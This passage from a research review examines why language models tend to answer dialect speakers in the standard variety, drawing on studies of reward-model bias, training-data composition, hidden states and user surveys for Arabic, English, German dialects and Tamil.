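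Judges don't need to hold anything against dialect for it to lose ground. They may have a typicality bias, which is a preference for text that feels familiar, regardless of its quality. A simple way to model this is to add α × log P_ref(reply | request) to the reward, so that replies the reference model finds likely get a bonus. The solution then becomes

P_new ∝ P_ref^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality / β)

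With α and β both at 0.1, the exponent is 2. Two replies of equal quality that start with probabilities of 30% and 70% end up at 16% and 84%, since 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49) ≈ 0.16. The variety that was already more likely gains, so the same bias would favor Egyptian Arabic if the reference model answered Egyptians mostly in Egyptian Arabic. The calculation also depends on people finding the same text familiar as the model does. Egyptians read dialect in private messages every day, but they are used to seeing explanations and advice in MSA, and most chatbot answers look more like explanations than messages.

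### Reward models and African American English

Reward models score dialect lower than the standard variety in some tests. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 requests from RewardBench, a standard test set that pairs each request with a better and a worse answer. They used software rules to convert both the requests and the answers into African American English.

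When both the requests and the answers were in dialect, the reward models' accuracy at picking the better answer fell by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models. When someone asked in Standard English for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model scored the refusal higher. When the request and the answers were in dialect, it scored the answer "1234" higher. Dialect users could therefore get answers that are worse in content as well as in the wrong variety.

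Mire and colleagues then tested matching directly by comparing the scores of the dialect and standard versions of the same answer. All 17 reward models scored the standard version higher, even when the request was in dialect. The researchers measured the gap as an effect size, the average difference in score divided by how much that difference varies, where 0.2 is usually called small and 0.8 large. The gap ranged from 0.34 to 0.85 for dialect requests and from 0.39 to 0.96 for standard requests. In 13 of the 17 models, it was smaller when the user wrote in dialect, but usually by no more than 0.1.

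These reward models are close to the kind that ignores the user, since they penalise dialect replies nearly as much when the user writes in dialect as when the user doesn't. Training with them would push all replies toward the standard, and could do so even if no request in the training data were in dialect. That may be how preference sets with under 1% dialect requests reduced matching in English. However, the link is not established, because Kou and colleagues' models learned from preference pairs by DPO rather than from these reward models.

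Tülu-2-7B is the one model that appears in both studies. Mire and colleagues tested it as one of their chat models trained with DPO, for which the reward is how much more likely the model is to give an answer than its reference version is. Its gap was slightly larger for dialect requests (0.45) than for standard ones (0.40), which agrees with the negative matching bonus that Kou and colleagues measured for African American English in this model.

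Some of the gap may be due to clumsy text rather than dialect. Students who speak African American English had rated some of the software's respellings as only moderately natural, at 3.01 out of 5. One converted answer contains "uploat" instead of "upload", which looks more like a typing error than dialect. A reward model could score such an answer lower without any bias against African American English.

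Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or spoken in African American English, each with a human translation into Standard English. The bias largely disappeared. Six reward models scored the standard version higher, nine scored the dialect version higher, and two showed no clear difference. But most of the texts were tweets, and the models scored them without any request, which they had not been trained to do. Neither test shows how reward models would score a natural, helpful answer that a dialect speaker had written to a real request.

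Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, tested ten other reward models and found that neither variety consistently scored higher. Elle gave them reasoning problems in Standard English and in African American English, each followed by the same correct answer. The standard version scored 0.43 higher on average on programming problems, while the dialect version scored slightly higher on logic (0.08) and planning (0.14), and there was no clear difference on mathematics. These differences were all small relative to the variation in scores.

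Elle also had the reward models score single words as answers to a question asking for "the greatest thing ever" in one word. Words and word fragments that occurred only in the dialect texts, such as *wanna* and *lil*, scored an average of 0.55 points higher than those that occurred only in the standard texts, such as *Calculate* and *regardless*. This shows that reward models do not subtract points for every dialect word. But it is weak evidence about dialect in real answers, since *Calculate* would be an odd reply to that question in any variety.

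The results for reasoning problems do not contradict those of Mire and colleagues, because Elle changed the variety of the request and kept the answer fixed. Preference tuning compares replies only with other replies to the same request. If a dialect request lowers the reward of every reply by 0.43, the normalising constant Z changes to compensate, and the probability of each reply stays the same. A penalty on the user's dialect affects the choice of variety only if it is larger for some replies than for others, and a test with one answer per problem cannot show whether it is.

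Elle's tests of nine base models bear more directly on the starting point of preference tuning. All nine gave the dialect version of a problem a lower probability than the standard version. On average, each word or word fragment was about 1.75 times less likely in the dialect version (a difference of about 0.56 in log probability). Elle also compared the changes that training on each text would make to the model. The changes for the two versions of the same problem were less alike (a similarity of 0.35) than those for two unrelated problems in Standard English (0.57). Deleting 15% of the letters from a standard text had about the same effect as switching to the dialect (0.36). Training on standard examples may therefore do little to improve a model's command of the dialect, although Elle did not train any models to check.

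### No test of Arabic judges

No published study appears to have tested whether reward models or Arabic-speaking raters score an MSA reply higher than an Egyptian reply with the same content, or to have measured those raters' typicality bias. Ferguson's account of how highly Arabs rated the standard is a reason to expect a bias toward MSA, but it dates from 1959 and concerns sermons and speeches more than chats.

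The closest evidence comes from the preparation of the Jais 3 data. The Jais Team used two language models to check the facts in answers about Arab countries. One of them, Qwen3.6-27B, flagged answers in dialect more often. Answers flagged only by the other, Gemma 4, were more likely to contain a real error. This hints that a language model can mistake dialect for poor quality, which would matter wherever such models replace human judges. However, the team gives no rates, and Qwen also flagged general answers more often. The team kept an answer unless both models flagged it, which limited the effect on the data.

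A proper test would need the same request and the same answer, each written by native speakers in both Egyptian Arabic and MSA. A reward model would score the four combinations. If the MSA answer scored higher by the same amount for both requests, the reward would favour MSA regardless of which variety the user wrote in. If the gap narrowed or reversed for the Egyptian request, the reward would encourage answering in the user's variety. Raters could choose between the same answers.

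Rewards computed by a program can also favour the standard variety, because a program needs fixed rules to check against. Two of the five task types in Jais 3's reinforcement learning are adding vowel marks and grammatical analysis, which deals largely with case endings. The dialects have no case endings or standard spelling, so a program can check much less in them. Such tasks give a model extra practice in formal Arabic. It is unknown whether this affects its replies to someone who writes in dialect, and in the English models, reinforcement learning with automatic checks changed matching very little.

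### Does MSA dominate inside the model?

Another possible cause lies in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent each word as the model processes it. If a model converted Egyptian Arabic into something like MSA internally, it would naturally reply in MSA. Two studies seem to give conflicting evidence on this.

Elshabrawy, Kaing and colleagues (2025), in *When Alignment Hurts*, conclude that the dominance of MSA does hold dialect back. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, to rewrite MSA sentences in 25 city dialects and the reverse, and interfered with its hidden states along the way:

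1. They trained a simple classifier to tell MSA from dialect using the hidden states alone.
2. From the classifier's weights, they worked out which directions in the space of hidden states were characteristic of MSA.
3. During fine-tuning, they added a penalty that grew as the hidden states extended further in those directions.
4. They retrained the classifier at intervals, because fine-tuning kept changing the hidden states.

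The penalty improved the dialect output by an average of 2.0 points on chrF++, a translation metric, compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Cairo gained most, rising from 16.9 to 21.8, while Tunis stayed about level at 17.8. The model became worse at writing MSA.

Elshabrawy and colleagues changed the hidden states and saw the output change, which is stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation would be. However, they intervened in only one small model, and its dialect output remained poor even after it improved. A second run that penalised randomly chosen directions would help to show whether the gain came from suppressing MSA or from restricting the hidden states in general. Their comparison of larger models also gave mixed results. In the early and middle layers, dialects whose hidden states pointed in a similar direction to those for MSA tended to get better output, possibly because the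 models could reuse what they knew from MSA.

Sallouh and colleagues fed parallel sentences in MSA and the same 25 dialects to five models, including BLOOM and Llama 3.1 8B, and compared the hidden states at each layer without changing the models. For every word or word fragment, they calculated whether its hidden state fitted its own variety better than each of the others. If MSA were dominant, words from all the dialects would fit MSA unusually well.

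Sallouh and colleagues found no sign that Arabic varieties were pulled mainly toward Modern Standard Arabic (MSA). Each variety attracted close to the 1/26, or 3.8%, expected if none dominated. In about 30% of comparisons, a figure that hardly changed from layer to layer, a word fitted another variety better than its own, but that variety was not usually MSA. The same method produced a clear peak in the middle layers when they applied it to separate languages, so it can detect this kind of pull when it is strong. They also found that the Arabic varieties overlap heavily, especially those of neighboring cities such as Rabat and Fes.

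The two results are compatible because "dominance" means something different in each study. Sallouh and colleagues found that dialect does not turn into MSA inside the model. Elshabrawy and colleagues found that one model learned to write dialect better when training pushed its hidden states away from MSA. If the varieties overlap heavily but none dominates, MSA forms could easily slip into dialect output, which could explain both results. The studies also used different models, which may account for some of the difference.

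Neither study tested which variety a model uses by default. Elshabrawy and colleagues named the dialect they wanted in every request, and Sallouh and colleagues analyzed how models process sentences, not how they reply to them. Heavy overlap may make dialect harder to write well, but it does not explain why Fanar hardly used Egyptian unless told to.

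## Swiss German and Tamil

If scarce text and loose spelling are enough to produce a formal default, that default should appear in Swiss German and Tamil as well as in Arabic. For each language, the developers of an open model have described its training data in enough detail to show how much dialect the model could have learned and at which stage. There is less evidence on what chat models write, and for Swiss German the closest studies cover dialects spoken in Germany.

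### Swiss German in the training of Apertus

Apertus is a family of open models built by two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). The launch announcement from Swisscom (2025), one of the first companies to use it, listed Swiss German among the languages that earlier models had underrepresented. A year later, Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026) also counted Swiss German dialects among the more than 1,800 languages in its training text. A place on that list can mean very little text, however. These are the amounts that Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, give for each stage of the first version:

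| Stage | Swiss German | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (multilingual web pages) | under 0.17% of documents | Standard German: 9.36% |
| SFT | 6,179 examples (0.15%) | Romansh: 46,170 examples (1.1%) |
| Preference tuning | no source named as Swiss German | about 453,000 requests in total |

The pretraining figure is an upper limit. The web pages came from FineWeb-2, a public collection, and the breakdown covers only its 40 largest languages, which do not include Swiss German. The fortieth, Latvian, has 7.75 million documents, so Swiss German has fewer. Standard German has 428 million, at least 55 times as many as Swiss German. The software that sorted the pages by language may have counted some dialect pages as Standard German.

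The developers applied their quality filter only to the 20 languages with the most text and randomly sampled text from the others. Pages labeled as Swiss German therefore did not go through the kind of filtering that had threatened the dialect text for Jais 3. The developers also collected 6.8 billion tokens of Swiss text, which they left out of pretraining to keep the model neutral. This text would have added little dialect anyway, because most of it is court decisions, parliamentary records and Swiss web pages in the major languages.

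About one in 680 SFT examples is in the Swiss German category. Millions of people speak Swiss German, yet Romansh, a separate national language with about 60,000 speakers, has more than seven times as many examples. The count also doesn't show how many of the Swiss German examples answer a dialect request in dialect. Those train the model to match the user, while requests to translate dialect into Standard German train it only to understand dialect. Hernández-Cano and colleagues name adapting the level of formality to the user as one aim of SFT, but with so few examples, the model had little opportunity to learn this for Swiss German.

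### A preference stage without Swiss German

Most of the requests in Apertus's preference stage came from data that Ai2 compiled for OLMo-2-32B, one of the models in which Kou and colleagues saw matching fall during DPO. The requests may not have the same effect on Apertus, because its developers generated new answers and scored them differently.

They used a method called Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), which rewards an answer by its rank:

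1. The SFT model writes ten answers to a request.
2. A reward model scores these ten and the answers chosen for training.
3. The reward of a training answer is the share of the ten that score no higher than it does. If six of them score no higher, the reward is 0.6.

Ranking can enlarge a slight bias against dialect. If the ten scores are 0.05 apart and the reward model takes 0.2 off an answer for being in dialect, the answer drops four places and its reward falls by 0.4. If the scores were a point apart, the same deduction would lower it by one place at most. So the bias matters most when the answers are about equally good and nothing else would decide between the two varieties.

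The settings for Apertus also give each place in the ranking a large effect. At the average answer length, the penalty for moving away from the SFT model corresponds to a β of about 0.03. In the exact solution, a difference of one place would therefore change the relative odds of two equally long answers by a factor of exp(0.1 / 0.03), or about 28. Real training does not reach that solution, and it is unknown whether this reward model has any bias against Swiss German.

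For controversial topics, the developers replaced the reward model with a language model that judged answers against a "Swiss AI Charter" of 11 articles. The charter draws on Swiss values, including multilingualism, and covers topics such as courtesy, privacy and sound reasoning. None of the one-line summaries of its articles mentions answering people in their own variety.

### What Apertus writes

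All these figures describe Apertus's training data. The listed benchmarks include questions about Switzerland in English, German, French, Italian and Romansh, and translation between German and Romansh. Apertus did better than Llama 3.3 70B at the translation. None of the benchmarks scores replies for Swiss German, so they cannot show whether the model writes it by default or on request, or whether post-training changed that.

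The figures may also be out of date. CSCS (2026) announced version 1.5 on July 24, 2026. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* reports that this version continues the training of the first, with 4 trillion more tokens for the small model and 2 trillion for the large one. According to the Apertus model card, the new version also accepts audio, which could matter for a dialect that people mostly speak, and a technical report with the training details will follow. The Swiss German share of the first version may not hold for the second.

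Targeted work can improve translation even into a small language such as Romansh. *Lia Rumantscha*, an October 2026 article on the Swiss media site persoenlich.com, reports that Apertus has become clearly better at translating into Romansh. The Romansh umbrella organization says its own translation system contributed to the improvement. Unlike Romansh, Swiss German has no official written form that such work could target.

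Apertus would be a good model for a stage-by-stage test in a diglossic language. Its developers published base and finished versions in two sizes and say they also released intermediate checkpoints. The last part of the base version's pretraining included some instruction data, but a drop in matching after that point would still show that later training had an effect.

Such a test could also compare a spelling difference with a dialect difference within one community, which the English trace could not. Swiss people write Standard German with *ss* where Germans write *ß*, as in *Strasse* and *Straße*, a difference only in spelling, like *colour* and *color*. A model might adopt the Swiss *ss* for a user from Zurich and still never write a sentence of Swiss German. With the users' nationality held constant, the comparison would show how much depends on the type of feature.

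### Bavarian on request

Winkler, Blaschke and Plank (2026), in *Indirect Question Answering in English, German and Bavarian*, needed Bavarian examples of questions with indirect answers. One of their hand-translated pairs is *Bin i z'fria?* ("Am I early?") and *A bissal* ("A little"). In Standard German, the pair would be *Komm ich zu früh?* and *Ein bisschen*. To get more examples, they tried nine language models, most of them small, picked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini because its Bavarian was the best, and used it to generate 1,500 pairs.

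Winkler and colleagues had asked for Bavarian, so this is a test of ability. A native speaker checked 100 of the pairs and found that 70% of the questions and 6% of the answers were in Standard German. So at least 64 of these pairs had a Standard German question and an answer containing some dialect. The researchers suspect that dialect questions are particularly rare in the training text.

The 6% figure overstates the quality of the answers, because anything with a trace of dialect counted as Bavarian. Many items contained only one dialect word. Others used the wrong auxiliary verb or gender, or read like the colloquial German spoken in many regions. Some got typical Bavarian grammar right, such as *is's* for *ist es* ("is it").

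Winkler and colleagues then asked 76 dialect speakers, most of them from Upper and Lower Bavaria, to rate ten answers from 0 to 3. GPT-4o-mini had written nine of the answers, and a person had translated the tenth:

| Question to the speakers | GPT-4o-mini | Human translation |
|---|---|---|
| Is it in dialect? | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Would you say it like this yourself? | 1.4 | 1.8 |

There is only one human sentence for comparison, so the exact gaps mean little. The second row is still informative, because even the human translation scored only 1.8. Bavarian varies by region, and speakers from the translator's own region rated the sentence higher. If a company asked people from all over Bavaria to judge dialect answers, many would mark down good sentences because they were in another region's dialect.

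GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, so newer models may write better Bavarian. By comparison, the slightly newer GPT-4.1-mini scored 96 out of 100 for dialect on its Egyptian translations in the test by Jon and colleagues. The two studies used different tasks and scales, but the difference is large enough to suggest that these models were much less able to write Bavarian than Egyptian Arabic.

### Words from Mainz

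Bui, Mager and colleagues (2026), in *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect*, tested 12 open models on the vocabulary of the dialect of Mainz, a city in western Germany. They digitized a 1966 dictionary of the dialect and gave the models 1,851 of its words, such as *Schimmes* ("hunger") and *Aaweiderworschd* ("pickled cucumber"). The models had to define each word in Standard German and, in a second test, supply the dialect word for a given definition.

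| Task | Average | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Define a Mainz word | 4.24% | 6.27% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| Produce a Mainz word from its definition | 0.56% | 1.51% (GPT-OSS 120B) |
| Define an English word | 86.89% | 91.69% (Llama 3.3 70B) |

The best score for definitions rose to 9.24% with worked examples in the prompt and to 8.37% with rules extracted from part of the dictionary. A language model judged whether each definition was correct. When the researchers checked 100 of its judgments, all of the rejections and 92% of the acceptances were right, so the true scores are probably slightly lower.

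The scores understate how well the models could hold a conversation with someone from Mainz. A dictionary of this kind favors unusual words, and the dialect has been losing them for decades, so some of today's speakers would fail on many entries too. Everyday dialect depends more on common words, such as *mir* or *mer* for both "we" and "me". The second test may also penalize models that know a word but not the dictionary's spelling of it. Even the dialect's name has at least two spellings, *Meenzerisch* and *Määnzerisch*.

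### How far these results apply to Switzerland

In the Arabic tests, Fanar went from almost no Egyptian to a moderate amount when the request named the dialect. But GPT-4o-mini stayed partly in Standard German even when told to write Bavarian, and the models in the Mainz study lacked the dialect's vocabulary. Much of the problem with these German dialects is therefore limited ability, because a model that cannot write a dialect will answer in the standard variety regardless of preference tuning. Neither German study compared a base model with its tuned version, so post-training could have weakened the ability, but the simpler explanation is that the models were trained on very little text in these dialects.

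Swiss German may be in a better position than the Mainz dialect. Bui and colleagues say that the Mainz dialect is dying out, partly because parents and teachers prefer Standard German, and that a regional form of German is slowly absorbing it. Swiss German has prestige and is used daily, but people write it mainly in private messages, so it is uncertain how much these advantages carry over to training data.

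Bavarian and Swiss users would also react differently to a reply that is only partly in dialect. Many people in Bavaria use forms between dialect and Standard German, so a colloquial sentence with one or two dialect words can pass as ordinary speech. Swiss speakers switch between two separate varieties, so the same mixture would probably sound like a German imitating Swiss German. A score that gives partial credit for a few dialect words would suit Bavarian better than Swiss German.

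### Five registers of Tamil

For Tamil, the most detailed evidence comes from Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026), in *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*. They trained a small model from scratch on 50 billion tokens, 58% of them Tamil, and released it in October 2026. Their report gives *Kalvi pathi oru Thirukkural sollu* ("tell me a Thirukkural couplet about education") as an example of how people type. The request is in colloquial Tamil written in Latin letters, but the Thirukkural is a classical work, so a good answer has to quote a couplet in classical Tamil and then explain it, ideally in the user's own Tamil. Requiring every word of the reply to match the user's variety would make the answer worse.

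The developers call this way of writing Tanglish, meaning Tamil in Latin letters, often with English words mixed in. They tested how well the base model predicted 541 passages from five registers, including formal modern prose, modern colloquial Tamil, literary books and Tanglish. They measured this in bits per character:

bits per character = −log₂ P(text) / number of characters

A lower figure means that the model predicted the text better. After pretraining, formal prose scored 1.034 and Tanglish 1.417, the worst of the five. On average, the model gave each next character a probability of about 49% in formal prose and 37% in Tanglish. At those rates, a 20-character passage of formal prose is about 200 times as probable as one of Tanglish. The comparison is approximate, because a Tamil character and a Latin letter don't carry the same amount of information.

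Colloquial Tamil also fell behind in another way, before any fine-tuning. For the last part of pretraining, the developers tried to raise quality by dropping the broad web crawls and using more text from curated and filtered sources. Prediction improved in all five registers, but least in colloquial Tamil, where the gain was 1.4%, compared with 12.8% for literary books. The literary figure is somewhat inflated because other passages from the same books were in the training text. Many developers now end pretraining this way, so other dialects could fall behind in the same way.

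### Where the colloquial text went

*Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation* (Madva, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language technology for Indian languages, states that the training text for language models is mostly in the formal variety, but does not measure the proportion. The records for Agaram's predecessor give a rough idea of it for Tamil. Its developers had 0.19 billion tokens of colloquial dialogue, not counting repeats, and they reclassified about 35 billion tokens of web text because the collections it came from were mostly formal modern prose. They classified whole collections at a time, so the 35 billion tokens must include some colloquial writing.

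Human-written Tanglish is also scarce, though less obviously. Agaram's training included about 1.35 billion tokens of Tamil in Latin letters, but people wrote only about 0.02 billion of them. The rest came from machine translation and from conversations another language model generated. If a translation system produces formal Tamil, converting its output into Latin letters leaves it formal. If much of the machine-made text is like that, Agaram may have learned to answer Tanglish with formal Tamil in Latin letters.

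Latin letters can also keep genuine spoken Tamil out of a collection. Kumaresan and colleagues extracted 320,902 characters from a 225-page textbook of spoken Tamil, but none were in Tamil script because the book used Latin letters or an outdated font encoding. A program that recognizes Tamil by its script would have discarded the kind of text that was in short supply.

### What fine-tuning did to register

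The finished Agaram model went through SFT but not preference tuning, which its developers considered and decided against. This makes the model useful for identifying which training stage causes flattening. If it answers colloquial requests in formal Tamil, preference tuning of Agaram itself cannot be the reason.

Whether it does so is not known. Kumaresan and colleagues measured the five registers on the base model. Their main tests of the chat model covered translation, knowledge, following instructions, calling software tools and the general quality of replies. To test general quality, they had another language model judge whether each reply was usable, meaning correct, complete and "in the right script". A stiff, literary answer in Latin letters would meet that standard. The judge rated 25 of 50 replies to everyday requests as usable, but we can't tell from this how many were in the user's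 register.

The SFT data could have shifted register in two ways. Other models, mainly Google's Gemma 4 31B, wrote most of the conversations, so Agaram learned its conversational style largely from Gemma's Tamil. The developers also raised the share of translation in the training answers from 1.4% to 20.6% after an earlier version translated poorly, while the share of general conversation fell from 59.3% to 30.4%.

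The developers made that change because of FLORES, a translation test based partly on Wikipedia. The earlier version had been better at conversation than the one before it, but its score for translating into Tamil had dropped from 54.3 to 47.6. The developers did not isolate a cause. One possibility is that the model had begun to write more colloquially. If the reference translations are in formal Tamil, an accurate colloquial translation loses points, as in the Arabic translation tests. The developers then required later versions to stay close to the old score, which could unintentionally select for formal Tamil.

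### What Tamil users wrote and liked

An earlier version of Agaram was open to the public for four days in October 2026. An AI system labeled the messages from the first two days: 45% were in Tanglish, 37% in English and only 13% in Tamil script. Tanglish was the register that the base model predicted worst. About half of the messages were greetings, small talk or questions about who the model was, exchanges in which a Tamil speaker would not use the literary language.

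About two thirds of these exchanges failed, usually because the reply was incoherent or off topic. In one case, the model replied in Tamil that it could not speak Tamil. These failures were so basic that register was hardly the main problem. Users could also vote on replies, but the developers found the votes unreliable because people approved of fluent Tamil answers that were wrong. Training a model on such votes would reward fluency. If literary Tamil strikes people as more fluent or more educated, as Ferguson's account suggests, their votes could favor it as well, though the developers did not examine this.

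Careful judgments by native speakers are rarer. In the project's only human rating of replies, Kumaresan, a native speaker, chose between two early versions on 30 requests without knowing which was which. He preferred the later version by 17 to 8, too small a margin to rule out chance. He judged overall quality, so his ratings can't replace a survey like the Bavarian one, in which 76 people rated how dialectal the replies were.

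Sarvam, an Indian company, makes larger models for many Indian languages. Kumaresan and colleagues compared Agaram with Sarvam-1, a base model of similar size trained on about 4 trillion tokens. Agaram scored higher on FLORES translation into Tamil (56.9 against 49.2), but Sarvam-1 scored far higher on reading comprehension. These scores don't show how Sarvam's chat models reply to formal, colloquial or mixed Tamil.

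One of the translation tests uses sentences from conversations. Agaram scored 42.0 on it when translating into Tamil, 14.9 points below its FLORES score. Its score for translating into English, which does not require writing any Tamil, was also lower than on FLORES, by 9.9 points. Much of the drop must therefore come from something other than writing Tamil, such as the many equally good ways to translate a short remark. At most, the remaining five points could reflect trouble with colloquial Tamil.

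### The same default without preference tuning

Arabic, Swiss German and Tamil all have a dialect without fixed spelling and far more text in another variety. As a rough comparison, FineWeb-2, the web collection used to train Apertus, has 57.8 million documents in Standard Arabic. Its 40 largest languages do not include any Arabic dialect, Swiss German, or any form of Tamil, so each of these has fewer than 7.75 million documents.

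When dialect text is scarce in the training data, a model can default to the formal standard even if the user writes in dialect. Suppose the data contain 10,000 documents in the standard variety and 50 in dialect, and 1% of the standard documents open with a dialect quotation, as a newspaper interview might. Then 150 documents open in dialect, and 100 of them continue in the standard. A model trained only to predict text should therefore assign a probability of about two thirds to the standard after a dialect opening. With 1,000 dialect documents instead of 50, dialect would follow in 1,000 of 1,100 cases, or 91%.

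The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why base models could match Egyptian Arabic fairly well and still fail in a dialect with less public text. Post-training could reduce a model's use of Egyptian Arabic, but in the other dialect the finished model may answer in the standard language because the base model already did. Changing the preference data for that dialect would then do little, because judges would rarely see a dialect answer.

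People usually use Latin letters when typing Tamil informally, so the script itself is a cue that the user is being casual. Arabic speakers can do the same with Arabizi, but many write dialect in Arabic script, where only the words and grammar mark it as dialect. Script offers no cue for Swiss German, because it uses the same alphabet as Standard German. A short message may contain only one or two words that distinguish it from misspelled Standard German, and a model that treats those words as typing errors would have no reason to reply in dialect.

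A formal reply from a finished model is therefore weak evidence that preference tuning has an effect in Swiss German or Tamil, though an effect remains possible. Comparing versions of the two open models could provide better evidence. In Agaram, any change in register between the base and chat versions must come from SFT. In Apertus, comparing the checkpoints before and after QRPO would isolate the preference stage, provided that the SFT version writes enough Swiss German for a loss to be visible.

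## What users want and how they react

Comparing checkpoints can show whether training removes dialect, but not whether users miss it. A common worry is that a model which answers only in the standard variety alienates people who write in dialect. Communication accommodation theory, which the psychologist Howard Giles and others developed to explain how people adjust their speech to one another, gives a reason to expect this. As Kou and colleagues summarize it, speakers can converge by moving toward the other person's way of speaking to win approval, diverge by stressing the differences, or keep their own variety. A chatbot that answers Egyptian Arabic in MSA does not converge, and a person who did the same in a friendly chat might seem cold.

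The theory also gives a reason for doubt, because speakers tend to converge toward the variety with more status. Dialect speakers may be so used to adapting to the standard that they don't expect the reverse.

"Alienation" can mean at least four different harms:

- The user does not know the standard well enough to follow the reply.
- The user follows the reply but finds it stiff, unnatural or distant.
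- The user gives up dialect in order to get good answers.
- The model thinks less of the user for writing in dialect.

Replying in dialect would help with the first harm and perhaps with the second and third, but it would not stop a model from judging the user.

### German dialect speakers want to be understood

Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?*, surveyed 327 speakers of German dialects and related regional languages in the autumn of 2023. Most spoke a dialect from Germany, 14% one from Switzerland and 6% one from Austria. The survey asked separately about tools that take dialect as input and tools that produce it. These are the shares in favor:

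| Tool | Understands dialect | Answers in dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual assistant, such as Siri or Alexa | 71% | 48% |
| Chatbot, such as ChatGPT | 52% | 34% |

Many more respondents wanted software to understand their dialect than to answer in it. On a five-point scale where 3 is neutral, respondents rated chatbots that answer in dialect 2.76 on average. Those who were not active in preserving their dialect gave an average rating of 2.59.

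One likely reason is that these dialects are mainly spoken. Of the respondents, 53% considered their dialect unsuited to writing, although 66% wrote it at least occasionally, most often in text messages. The dialects' reliance on speech would also explain why assistants, which usually use speech, did better than chatbots. Some respondents feared that software would not reproduce their dialect accurately. The Bavarian survey, in which even a human translation got a mediocre rating, suggests that their concern is reasonable.

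Of the 46 Swiss respondents, 87% wanted assistants that understand dialect, significantly more than among respondents from Germany and Austria. For answers in dialect, Blaschke and colleagues report a significant difference only for speakers of Low German, a regional language of northern Germany, who were keener on chatbots that use it. Swiss users might also be expected to want answers in dialect, since Swiss German has more prestige than most of the other dialects, and with so few Swiss respondents the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference.

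The 34% figure is weak evidence of what people want after writing to a chatbot in dialect. It includes the third of respondents who never write their dialect and would have little use for such a chatbot. Only 14% knew of any language technology for their dialect, so most were judging something they had never tried. The researchers also recruited partly through dialect societies, which probably made the sample more enthusiastic than the general population.

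Hardly any of these respondents would have trouble reading a reply in Standard German, since German dialect speakers today usually speak it as well. Assuming that dialect speakers can read the standard language is safer in Germany than in Egypt or Sudan.

### Arabic speakers

*LLM Alignment for the Arabs* (2025) recommends learning from the German survey when studying which varieties Arabic speakers want to use with technology. According to the paper, one person might choose MSA for some purposes, dialect for others, and English or French for still others. The existing Arabic studies are narrower.

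The most direct evidence comes from interviews with 15 people from Algeria, Egypt, Lebanon, Saudi Arabia, Sudan and Tunisia in *Language and artificial intelligence in Arab societies* (Bencherrat and Baghor, 2025). Ten said that AI tools impose a uniform formal style, and nine said that the tools' language reflects an elite or idealized user. These answers fit the second harm, a distant tone. Bencherrat and Baghor also report that people often adapt their writing to what the tools can handle, which is the third harm. They stress that the counts are illustrative and do not represent Arabic speakers in general.

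Eleven of the 15 participants wanted developers to include dialects in training data. They may not all have been asking for replies in dialect, since such data would also help models understand it. Only three participants said that the tools could understand their dialect, yet when Al Kautsar and colleagues tested GPT-5's comprehension, it did as well in dialect as in MSA. The interviews took place between October 2024 and March 2025, when models were weaker. Replies in MSA could also make a model seem worse at dialect than it is, because someone who writes in Sudanese Arabic and gets a vague reply in MSA can't easily tell whether the model understood or guessed.

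The participants were mainly students, translators, bloggers and other people who write for an audience, so they probably read MSA easily. The interviews included no one with little schooling, so they cannot show how common the first harm is, though it may be the most serious of the four.

Two older studies compared MSA with dialect directly. In one of them, *The effect of Arabic language type on banking chatbots adoption*, Hmoud, Shishan and colleagues (2023) studied 429 people in two groups, one for each variety. Expected ease of use influenced people's willingness to use the chatbot only in the dialect group, and expected usefulness had no effect in either group. These findings help explain people's reasons, but they don't show whether more people would use a bank's chatbot if it wrote in dialect.

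*Effects of Culture on the Credibility of Robot Speech* (Andrist, Ziadee and colleagues, 2015) tested robots that spoke either MSA or the local dialect to 32 people. Practical knowledge and skillful phrasing raised a robot's credibility most when it spoke dialect. Perhaps MSA speakers have some authority from the start, while dialect speakers have to earn it. This is only a possibility, because the study had few participants and used robots instead of chatbots.

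For Tamil, the public trial of Agaram showed which varieties people wrote in. It did not show which variety they wanted in return.

### Reactions to replies in dialect

The studies so far asked people mostly about hypothetical tools or general impressions. Researchers working on English have had speakers rate actual replies.

Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, collected everyday messages in ten varieties of English and had native speakers rate the replies of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now long out of date. By default, GPT-3.5 answered in something close to Standard English. For the eight varieties other than standard American and British English, its replies had only 2% to 16% as many distinctive features as the messages.

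Raters found the replies to these eight varieties 25% more demeaning, 19% more stereotyping, 15% more condescending and 8% less natural than the replies to the two standard varieties. They rated the replies about as warm and friendly, and 10% more respectful. Each variety had its own messages and raters, so these figures do not show that Standard English caused the problems. Some speakers of standard American and British English also called the replies very formal or stilted.

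The researchers ran a better test by telling GPT-3.5 to imitate the style of the message. For the eight varieties, raters found the imitations 15% less formal, but also 10% more stereotyping and 6% worse at understanding the message. Naturalness, warmth and condescension did not change significantly. If Standard English had been the main reason the replies felt condescending, good imitations should have made them less condescending, but these imitations were probably not good. One Singaporean called the exaggerated Singlish in a reply "slightly cringeworthy", while another found some replies too formal and "a little robotic".

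Raters found GPT-4's imitations 7% warmer and 14% more stereotyping than GPT-3.5's. Fleisig and colleagues had no ratings of GPT-4 without imitation, so they could not separate the effect of imitation from the effect of changing the model.

For *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) took 100 written dialogues in which one speaker had a role such as doctor, teacher or shop assistant, and treated that speaker as the chatbot. Three language models rewrote the chatbot's lines with a low, medium or high amount of African American English. Twelve students who frequently used the dialect rated the results. The Standard English version did best on every quality, with especially large leads in trustworthiness and suitability for the role. The versions with the most dialect did worst.

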